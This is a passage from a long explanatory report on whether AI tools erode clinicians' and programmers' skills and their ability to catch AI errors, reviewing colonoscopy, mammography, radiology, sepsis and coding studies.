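Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. Doctors with this much experience are unlikely to have forgotten within weeks what an adenoma looks like. The paper cites an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using detection software. A doctor used to waiting for the software's box may search less thoroughly without it. That would harm patients just as lost skill would, but it might be much easier to reverse.

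### Other explanations

Patients in the later period included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so even a small shift in age matters. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether a patient was under 60, but they did not adjust for age more finely than that. They also did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

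Workload is another possible cause. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. These figures leave out screening colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload probably rose by less. Doctors may have hurried, or the patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether they hurried.

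The results on days with the AI switched on don't show whether doctors lost skill either. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies on those days, which is also below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. They may have become so much less thorough that the software only partly made up for it, but the rate would also have fallen if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

Much of the fall also came from a few doctors. The five female doctors did about a quarter of the unaided procedures but account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. Their detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the fourteen men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be chance.

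Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest beforehand, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, whether or not it introduces AI.

Margondai and colleagues summarise a further objection, that two secondary measures did not fall significantly. This is less damaging than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of a fifth.

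van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the result but call it "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust the AI to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. That would fit the steady count of advanced adenomas, but the study did not measure where the doctors directed their attention. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori described the work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

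### Norway and Japan

Two later studies tested the hypothesis, and neither found a loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years.

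| Study | Doctors | When they worked without AI | Unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | On some days, while using AI on others | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | After the AI was gone | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | After the AI was gone | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |
| Okumura and colleagues | No beginners | In rooms without AI | Did not decline |

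Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. Among the six experienced doctors, three found more growths than before and three found fewer. The margin of error for this group includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. That difference can't explain the Japanese result, because the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with AI and without it. But ordinary improvement over three years could have hidden some loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the Japanese study reassuring but notes that it covered a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI.

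The Norwegian trial also counted only growths of at least 5 millimetres, so it would have missed the same change if the Polish doctors mainly stopped finding smaller adenomas. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more growths with the AI than without it, which may mean that they largely ignored it. If so, they were unlikely to become dependent on it.

Other specialties have even less evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI only in the Polish study. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms (breast X-rays) detected less when they expected AI support, but those readers had not spent months working with AI, so the result shows only an effect of expectation. Pathology and surgery still lack a comparable test.

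### What patients gain while the AI is on

A possible loss of skill has to be weighed against the benefits of AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. In Denmark, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a rate of 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without. The Danish gain was significant only among experts, while in Norway only the less experienced doctors benefited. Margondai and colleagues describe another trial that found no benefit.

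Finding more adenomas with AI may not prevent more cancers, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* notes that researchers still need large studies to find out whether better detection reduces cancer and deaths. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, reports that without the AI, doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers and also more large adenomas. The letter suggests that the boxes draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. A gap that large could also mean that the two groups of patients differed in some way, since the study matched them statistically instead of randomising them.

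Breast screening provides much better evidence of a benefit. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and higher-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas.

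Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening and the next one, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. This difference was not statistically significant, but the results showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

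The benefit of AI may depend on how a clinic organises its reading. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes an American study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram. The study compared 24,520 mammograms read with AI to 21,630 from earlier years and found no significant benefit from the AI.

MASAI's results reflect any decline in the radiologists' vigilance while they worked with the AI, but the trial did not test how well they read without it afterwards. A 44% cut in reading is welcome where radiologists are scarce, but it also gives them much less practice.

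### When would patients be worse off?

Suppose AI raises detection by *g* percentage points when it is on, compared with the doctors' old performance, and lowers it by *L* points when it is off. If doctors work without it in a share *s* of procedures, patients lose overall when

*s* × *L* > (1 − *s*) × *g*

If AI adds 8.1 points, as in the colonoscopy trials, and doctors who are used to it lose 6 points without it, as in Poland, patients are worse off overall only when doctors work without AI in more than 57% of procedures. But the true gain may be smaller. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in the trials' comparison groups may have done worse because they used AI at other times. If that accounts for 6 of the 8.1 points, the true gain is only 2.1 points, and patients are worse off when doctors work without AI in more than 26% of procedures. If the raw Polish figures reflect the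 AI's effect alone, patients did worse even when it was on.

The same reasoning strongly favours AI in Swedish breast screening. Even if radiologists could find no cancers without it, the AI would have to be unavailable for more than 8% of mammograms before patients were worse off than under the old system. Ordinary breakdowns are unlikely to affect that many.

An unnoticed fault is a more serious threat than an outage. If an update caused the software to score one type of tumour as low risk, mammograms showing that tumour would go to a single radiologist with no mark on them. Patients could then be worse off if the fault was common enough and radiologists had lost the habit of searching unmarked images.

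Losing some skills does little harm. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons could treat many of those complications without opening it. That outcome depended on better tools becoming available to handle the failures, whereas in screening, doctors risk losing the skill they need to notice that the tool is failing.

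### Do trainees fail to learn?

Trainees might be more vulnerable than experienced doctors, because they could start relying on AI before learning to search for themselves. The Polish study can't show whether this happens. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes the study's fall as largest among less experienced endoscopists, but all 19 endoscopists in the study were experienced.

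The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found growths in 39.5% of colonoscopies with the AI, up from 31.9%. Once they stopped using it, their rate was not significantly different from where it had started, after adjustment for changes in their patients. The AI apparently had no lasting effect on their skill, good or bad, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. All seven had also done at least 100 before the trial began, so the trial provides little evidence about doctors who learn with AI from the first day.

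*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that case. It compares the later, independent work of endoscopists who had trained with AI with that of endoscopists who had trained without it, and reports better quality measures for the first group. Only six doctors took part, so a single talented trainee could have accounted for much of the difference.

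Radiology has a similar result. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), junior radiologists learned to recognise cleft lip and palate on scans of unborn babies. Over four rounds of training and exams, a group that trained with AI detected 86% to 90% of the clefts, compared with 77% to 83% for a conventionally trained group. The paper describes individual trainees' exam results "with and without AI support", so some of the AI group's advantage may come from help during the exams rather than from learning.

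These studies are small, but none found that trainees failed to learn. The evidence for concern comes mostly from surveys. Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* found that 77% of 203 doctors and 70% of 152 nurses in the United States were concerned about deskilling. The company, which commissioned the survey, sells information tools to hospitals. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 88% of 1,692 physicians were at least mildly concerned about skill loss, and those early in their careers worried more. eMarketer's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* adds that 70% were very or somewhat concerned about the students and residents now in training.

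Doctors may well notice changes in their own work before researchers can measure them. But news coverage also shapes what they worry about, and it has sometimes claimed more than the evidence supports. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) presents the Polish study as showing how quickly AI can erode human abilities. The article quotes Mori's warning that more studies are needed, but leaves out the Norwegian trial, which Mori co-wrote and which had appeared two weeks earlier.

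### A box on the screen

The colonoscopy software ranks low on the four-stage scale of automation because it analyses the picture but leaves every decision and action to the doctor. The experiments on degrees of automation therefore suggest that it should have only a small effect on skill. If the Polish result is real, keeping people in charge of decisions is not enough to preserve their ability to notice things.

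The software is also less of an informating tool than it first appears, because the box it draws shows doctors where to look but not how to search or which parts of the bowel they haven't seen.

Another design could give doctors feedback on their own search and still leave them to find the adenomas themselves. It could alert them when they may have left part of the bowel wall out of view or withdrawn the camera too quickly. Current AI devices don't do this, as Levartovsky and Kopylov point out in a letter about the Polish study.

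## Do clinicians catch more errors when AI informs them than when it gives a verdict?

Software that gave doctors feedback on how they searched a scan would informate their work, while software that labels the scan "normal" or "cancer" gives a verdict. To compare the two, researchers could build both from the same AI and count how many of its errors doctors catch with each. The closest large experiment instead compared giving doctors an AI's predictions with giving them the patient's medical history.

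In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays drawn from 324 past patients at Stanford. They saw some X-rays alone and others with the AI's predictions, the patient's history, or both. The AI, CheXpert, gave a probability for each abnormality, such as a 30% chance of a cloudy patch in the lung. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. CheXpert was trained only on X-rays, so it lacked the information in the history.

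The radiologists gave their own probability for each abnormality and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the standard. If the specialists judged an abnormality to be present and a radiologist gave it a 70% chance, the radiologist's error was 30 percentage points.

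The radiologists' average error was about 22 points. Seeing the patient's history reduced it by 4.0%, or a little under one point. Seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly change the average error, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, since their answers were 18.3% closer to the AI's when they could see its predictions.

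Autor and Manyika (2025) overstate the result in *A Better Way to Think About AI* when they write that the radiologists' accuracy declined. More usefully, they argue that CheXpert made a poor partner because it was designed to read scans in place of a radiologist. Two doctors who disagree can ask each other what they missed, but a radiologist who disagreed with CheXpert could only choose between its figure and their own.

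This experiment is only weak evidence for informating with AI, because the history came from the patient's record rather than from an AI, and radiologists often have it anyway. The effect was also small, and the specialists who set the standard had seen the history, which probably gave a slight advantage to radiologists who had seen it too. An AI could informate by finding the three relevant facts in a long medical record, but the experiment didn't include such a tool.

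### Counting the same evidence twice

The AI's average effect was close to zero because its benefits and harms cancelled out. Its predictions helped when they gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and did harm when the probability was in the uncertain middle range. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but hindered those who would otherwise have been confident, and usually right, that there was no abnormality.

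An ideal reasoner would not do worse with more information. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own judgement. It uses log odds, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*) for a probability *p*:

final log odds = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × the radiologist's own log odds

An ideal reasoner would set both weights at 1 and count only what the AI adds to what they already know. The best-fitting weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologist's own judgement. Radiologists therefore gave the AI too little weight, which the paper calls automation neglect. By itself, this would only have reduced the benefit of the AI, because someone who adjusts too little in the right direction still gets closer to the truth.

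The harm came from a second mistake, which was that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 20% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 50%, then sees that the AI gives 40%. That is double the usual rate, so it looks like further evidence for the abnormality, and with the weights above the radiologist would raise the estimate to about 56%. But the AI's figure reflects the same shadow. If the AI usually gives such shadows more than 40% when the abnormality is real, the radiologist should have lowered the estimate.

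The researchers estimated that this mistake would mislead radiologists in 22.5% of readings. The AI's predictions increased the average error in those readings by about 4 points. In the quarter of readings where the model predicted a clear benefit, the AI's predictions reduced the average error by 9.5 points, and in the rest they increased it by about 3 points.

Given these habits, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital would usually do better to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist who can't see the AI's prediction. For cloudy patches in the lung, radiologists would take part in about half of the cases if a missed diagnosis was serious enough. This division would reduce the average error, but nobody would look at the cases in which the AI was confident, so its mistakes in those cases would go unnoticed. The hospital would also need radiologists to check a sample of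 them.

Training might also change the result. The radiologists had seen fifty examples of the AI's output before they started, which may not be enough to learn when to trust it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis which found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from the AI. Experience did not reliably predict who would gain.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

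Underusing a good AI wastes some of its value, but oversight depends on what people do when it makes a mistake. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

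The doctors scored an average of 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted it, so the effect on those who read it may have been larger. Every doctor in the trial took the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, but flawed advice still lowered the scores of doctors who had it.

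*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment that tested whether experience protects people from an AI's errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists use a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. A system that they believed to be a new AI product suggested a rating for each. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

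| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the advice was right, but when it was wrong, the experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the beginners to give the correct rating. Even the experienced readers gave the wrong rating more than half the time in those cases.

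The size of the effect may differ in a real clinic because the AI was simulated and the researchers deliberately made it look reliable at first. The figures also compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, and right advice may have raised the scores in the middle column. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included an unaided baseline, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy well below it.

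Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan clearly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

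The form of the advice may partly explain why these experts resisted it better than those in the mammogram study. The aneurysm software marked a place on the scan, so a reader could check whether that artery bulged. A suggested rating for a whole mammogram gives the reader nothing so specific to check. *Cognitive reshaping* cites evidence that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, which fits this explanation. But each experience group in the aneurysm study had only three readers, and a false alarm may be easier to dismiss than a wrong rating.

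### Agreement in everyday practice

These experiments capture a single session. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as their hospital system introduced AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year.

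Radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right or stopped checking so carefully, or the software may have improved. The rejection rate alone isn't enough to tell which, but it limits how many false alarms the radiologists can have caught. If 15% of the AI's flags were false, radiologists who rejected 12% of all flags caught at most 80% of the false ones.

Patient deaths did not change, even though each radiologist was reading almost twice as many scans a month. That is reassuring about the system as a whole, but counting deaths is too imprecise to show whether radiologists missed more of the AI's errors. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them, so a patient's protection from a false alarm may have depended a good deal on which radiologist was on duty.

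### Do explanations expose a bad model?

A verdict might be safer if the AI also showed its reasons. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They read descriptions of patients who were struggling to breathe, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Everyone saw predictions from a standard AI model for some patients and from a deliberately biased model for others. Half also saw an explanation with each prediction.

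In Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one of the biased models gave a high chance of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. A heatmap explained each prediction by colouring the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced it. For this model, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in old age. A clinician who saw colours on the bones rather than the lungs had a strong clue that something was wrong.

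| Help from the AI | Change in accuracy from a 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmap recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, but even a 7.2-point recovery would leave clinicians doing worse than without the AI. In an interview published by The Hospitalist, Jabbour said the team had meant the flaws to be obvious and was surprised that participants still relied on the predictions.

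The heatmap shows which part of the image the model relied on, but not what it inferred from it. To use the heatmap as a warning, clinicians have to know what it is, recognise that the coloured area has nothing to do with the disease, and distrust a prediction that may look plausible. The study surveyed fairly young clinicians online. Specialists might have read the heatmaps better, but the clinicians tested are the ones who decide on treatment.

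Written explanations give doctors more reasoning to question. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave them 20 published cases with scans. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The first saw a single diagnosis, the second saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the third saw step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

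Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. Gains from the single diagnosis and the ranked list were smaller and could be due to chance. The figures for wrong answers don't support very well Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's mistakes. Doctors followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time when they saw almost no explanation. The reasoning group's advantage seems to have come mainly from GPT-4 being right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75% when it didn't) and from doctors being somewhat more willing to accept right answers when they saw the reasoning.

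When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning brought no significant benefit. That comparison is a weak test because it drops many of the cases in which the AI could have made a difference. A separate analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4's answers were correct still favoured the reasoning.

Doctors did worst at catching errors with the ranked list, giving the AI's first choice in 63.3% to 80.0% of the cases where it was wrong. This is surprising because a list of alternatives sounds more informative than a single verdict and resembles how doctors are supposed to think. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make the list seem complete, so doctors stop looking for others. GPT-4's first choice was also wrong more often in this format, but the set of cases was partly different, and some of them may have been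 harder.

Radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis from GPT-4 often didn't find the right one. Those who saw its reasoning gave a different answer in about 70% of the cases it got wrong. But GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so this group can have reached the correct diagnosis in at most about 37% of those cases. They also overrode some of GPT-4's correct diagnoses, and lost more correct answers that way than they gained by fixing its mistakes.

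Whether the radiologists were needed depends on whether the AI will keep performing as it did in the test. An advocate of automation could reasonably doubt that they were. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists several other comparisons in which AI outperformed doctors, including in diagnosis and choosing treatments. But the test used 20 published cases, for which someone had already chosen the relevant scan and written a short summary of the patient, while in a hospital somebody has to notice when the summary is wrong.

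### Who goes first?

The timing of advice may matter as much as its form. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, especially when they saw a language model's explanation first. An explanation might help clinicians check a diagnosis they have already made, but it can also steer their judgment if they read it beforehand.

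But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, and had very little effect afterwards. These findings are compatible, because doctors who are open to advice will accept more good advice and more bad advice. A hospital that mainly wants accurate diagnoses from a reliable AI might show the advice early. One that relies on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes has good reason to ask for their opinion first, though it should expect to lose some of the AI's benefit.

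An informating tool could avoid part of this dilemma by supplying facts early and withholding its diagnosis. For example, it might show that a patient's kidney function has worsened over three days and leave the doctor to work out why. The choice of facts could still mislead the doctor, but there would be no suggested diagnosis to accept.

### Two ways to warn about sepsis

Hospitals use AI to look for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly and is hard to recognise early. These systems usually calculate a risk score from the patient's record and send an alert when the score passes a threshold. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested one such model, made by Epic, a large supplier of medical records software. At the threshold examined, the model would have raised an alert for 18% of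 all hospital stays and still missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

A better model would miss fewer patients, but an alert shows only that the software has found a high risk. The doctor still has to work out whether the patient has sepsis and what to do next. After enough false alarms, a doctor might understandably dismiss the next one without looking.

In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked why clinicians had abandoned a sepsis tool in their records system. They concluded that AI should help with the earlier stages of a diagnosis, such as forming hypotheses and gathering data. Their prototype, SepsisLab, shows how a patient's risk may develop, how uncertain the prediction is, and which further lab tests would reduce that uncertainty.

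Suppose SepsisLab estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at between 20% and 70% and indicates that a blood lactate test would narrow the range most. The doctor can then order the test. Unlike a second opinion on an X-ray, the result is new evidence about the patient, so the doctor is less likely to count the same evidence twice. The result could also expose a mistake in the original prediction.

The design is promising, but the AI still directs doctors' attention. If the model wrongly rates a test as uninformative, it may steer them away from the result that would have shown the error. SepsisLab also gives a risk prediction, so it mixes informating with a verdict. Zhang and colleagues had only six clinicians assess the prototype's design. They did not measure how many wrong predictions these clinicians caught, or compare their performance with that of clinicians who saw only a score.

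### Questioning an opaque tool

Doctors can also make a verdict more informative by investigating it. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, watched radiologists use AI in three departments of a large American hospital. One department looked for breast cancer, one looked for lung cancer, and one estimated children's bone age from X-rays. In all three, the AI often disagreed with a radiologist's first judgement without giving reasons, which left the radiologists less certain.

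Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements. When the AI disagreed with them, they went back to the images and tried to relate its finding to what they knew, which Lebovitz and colleagues call interrogating the AI. Radiologists in the other two departments did not develop this habit and generally left the AI's results out of their decisions.

The departments used different tools for different tasks, so the radiologists' habits may not explain the whole difference. The study also did not count the errors each department caught. It does suggest that an opaque tool can still prompt a useful second look if doctors have the time and knowledge to take one. Under a daily quota, ignoring the AI or accepting its answer would be much quicker.

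It remains uncertain whether clinicians catch more errors when AI informs them than when it gives a verdict. Trials show that wrong verdicts mislead many doctors, including experienced ones, and that adding an explanation does not reliably prevent this. Replacing the verdict with better information could plausibly help, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Very few studies vary only the form of help. Jabbour's trial comes close, since both groups saw the same models' predictions, but it tested adding a heatmap to the verdict, not removing the verdict. A trial that gave one group the AI's diagnosis and another only the measurements behind it, with the same errors hidden in both, would test the choice that hospitals face.

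## Do programmers who delegate to AI learn enough to check it?

Programmers can switch between automating and informating at any moment, because the same chatbot can write code for them or explain how to write it. Their choice affects what they learn. Someone who never learned how a program works may struggle to notice an AI's mistakes in it, so the never-skilling that researchers have looked for in trainee doctors is a risk for programmers too.

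### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this for the AI company Anthropic on 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. All knew the programming language Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program do several things at once, such as continuing other work while it waits for another computer to reply.

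Participants had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks: writing a timer that counts the seconds while other functions run, and writing a function that looks up records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. In two earlier pilots, 25% to 35% of the people told not to use AI had used it anyway, so the researchers switched to a platform where they could check screen recordings.

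According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the summary probably overstates the difference slightly. If the assistant had no effect, a gap this large would occur in only about one experiment in a hundred.

The assistant saved very little time. People who had it took about 23 minutes and those without it took about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The real saving may have been larger, because four people without AI ran out of time and their recorded times stopped at the limit. But some people with the assistant spent up to 11 minutes in total on their questions to it.

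The quiz covered three skills that people need for checking an AI's code: debugging (finding and diagnosing errors), reading code, and understanding the ideas behind the library. The gap was widest for debugging and narrowest for reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance, and the quiz had only 14 questions, so the ranking is tentative. It does fit the number of errors people ran into during the tasks, which was typically three for programmers without AI and one for AI users. Programmers learned how Trio works from some of these errors. For example, certain functions never run if a programmer calls them without telling the program to wait for them, and a warning appears when this happens. Someone who has puzzled over that warning is more likely to spot the same mistake in an AI's code.

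Anthropic sells AI for coding, so its commercial interest runs against this result.

### Handing over the work or asking about it

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and identified six patterns of use.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
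| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Having the assistant write all the code is automating on a small scale. The seven people who asked only conceptual questions came closest to informating, because they used the AI to understand the library, then wrote the code and fixed their errors themselves. The five who got both code and explanations combined the two, much as Zuboff thought informating could build on automating.

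The programmers who handed troubleshooting over to the AI scored lowest and took the longest. They had delegated diagnosis, the skill an overseer most needs to keep.

The two people who questioned the assistant about its finished code had, until then, worked almost exactly like those who delegated everything. A manager who saw only the code could not have told which of them understood it. The nine people who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as the nine who pasted it.

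These results don't show that asking better questions causes higher scores. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that participants chose their own pattern. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or have known more to begin with. The twelve people in the three high-scoring patterns averaged about 69%, close to the score of the group without AI. They may still have learned less than they would have without AI, because the most engaged half of the group without AI probably scored above its average too.

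Explanations can become another way to avoid the work. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), some developers read the AI's explanation instead of the code, and one reported missing "a lot of vital information" that the code would have given them.

### Assigning people an agent or a chatbot

To test whether the way people use AI changes what they learn, researchers have to assign people a way of using it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *(Im)Paired Programming* by randomly assigning one of two AI tools to 54 computer science students, who built a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Some students had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short explanations or generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

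Students with the agent finished faster and built better websites, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. This time, self-selection can't explain the gap. They did worse on three of the four kinds of question, which asked them to recognise parts of their code or say what a part was for. There was no clear gap on the fourth kind, which asked them to predict how the website would behave if someone changed a line. That is arguably the closest of the four to reviewing an AI's edits.

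Everyone then had to add features to their website using only the chatbot. The agent users did about as well as the others, apparently because they started with better code. After adjusting for the quality of the first website, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent users did worse. The adjusted result is weaker evidence than the raw comparison, since a student who built a poor website with an agent may differ in many ways from one who built an equally poor website without one.

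The study also shows why finished work is becoming a poor guide to skill. Among students who used the chatbot, those who knew more about web programming built better websites. Nearly all the students who used the agent built good websites, but those who knew less about web programming understood their own sites less well.

Careful review seemed to help only partly. Agent users who accepted changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted them automatically. But the careful reviewers also knew more at the start, and they still scored below the chatbot users' average.

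### Finding planted faults

Quiz scores are only a substitute for the catch rate. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured something closer to it. They asked 35 students, academics and professional developers to write one short program by hand, write another with an AI chatbot, and read the description of a third without writing it. The researchers then planted faults in all three programs and asked the participants to find them. They had not told the participants beforehand that they would test comprehension.

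| Program | Planted faults found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants missed 16 of 140 faults in the code they had written by hand and 28 of 140 in the code they had written with AI. They also took longer to find each fault in the AI-assisted code, a statistically significant difference. Still, they did much better with it than with code they had never seen, so they had learned something from prompting and fitting the pieces together.

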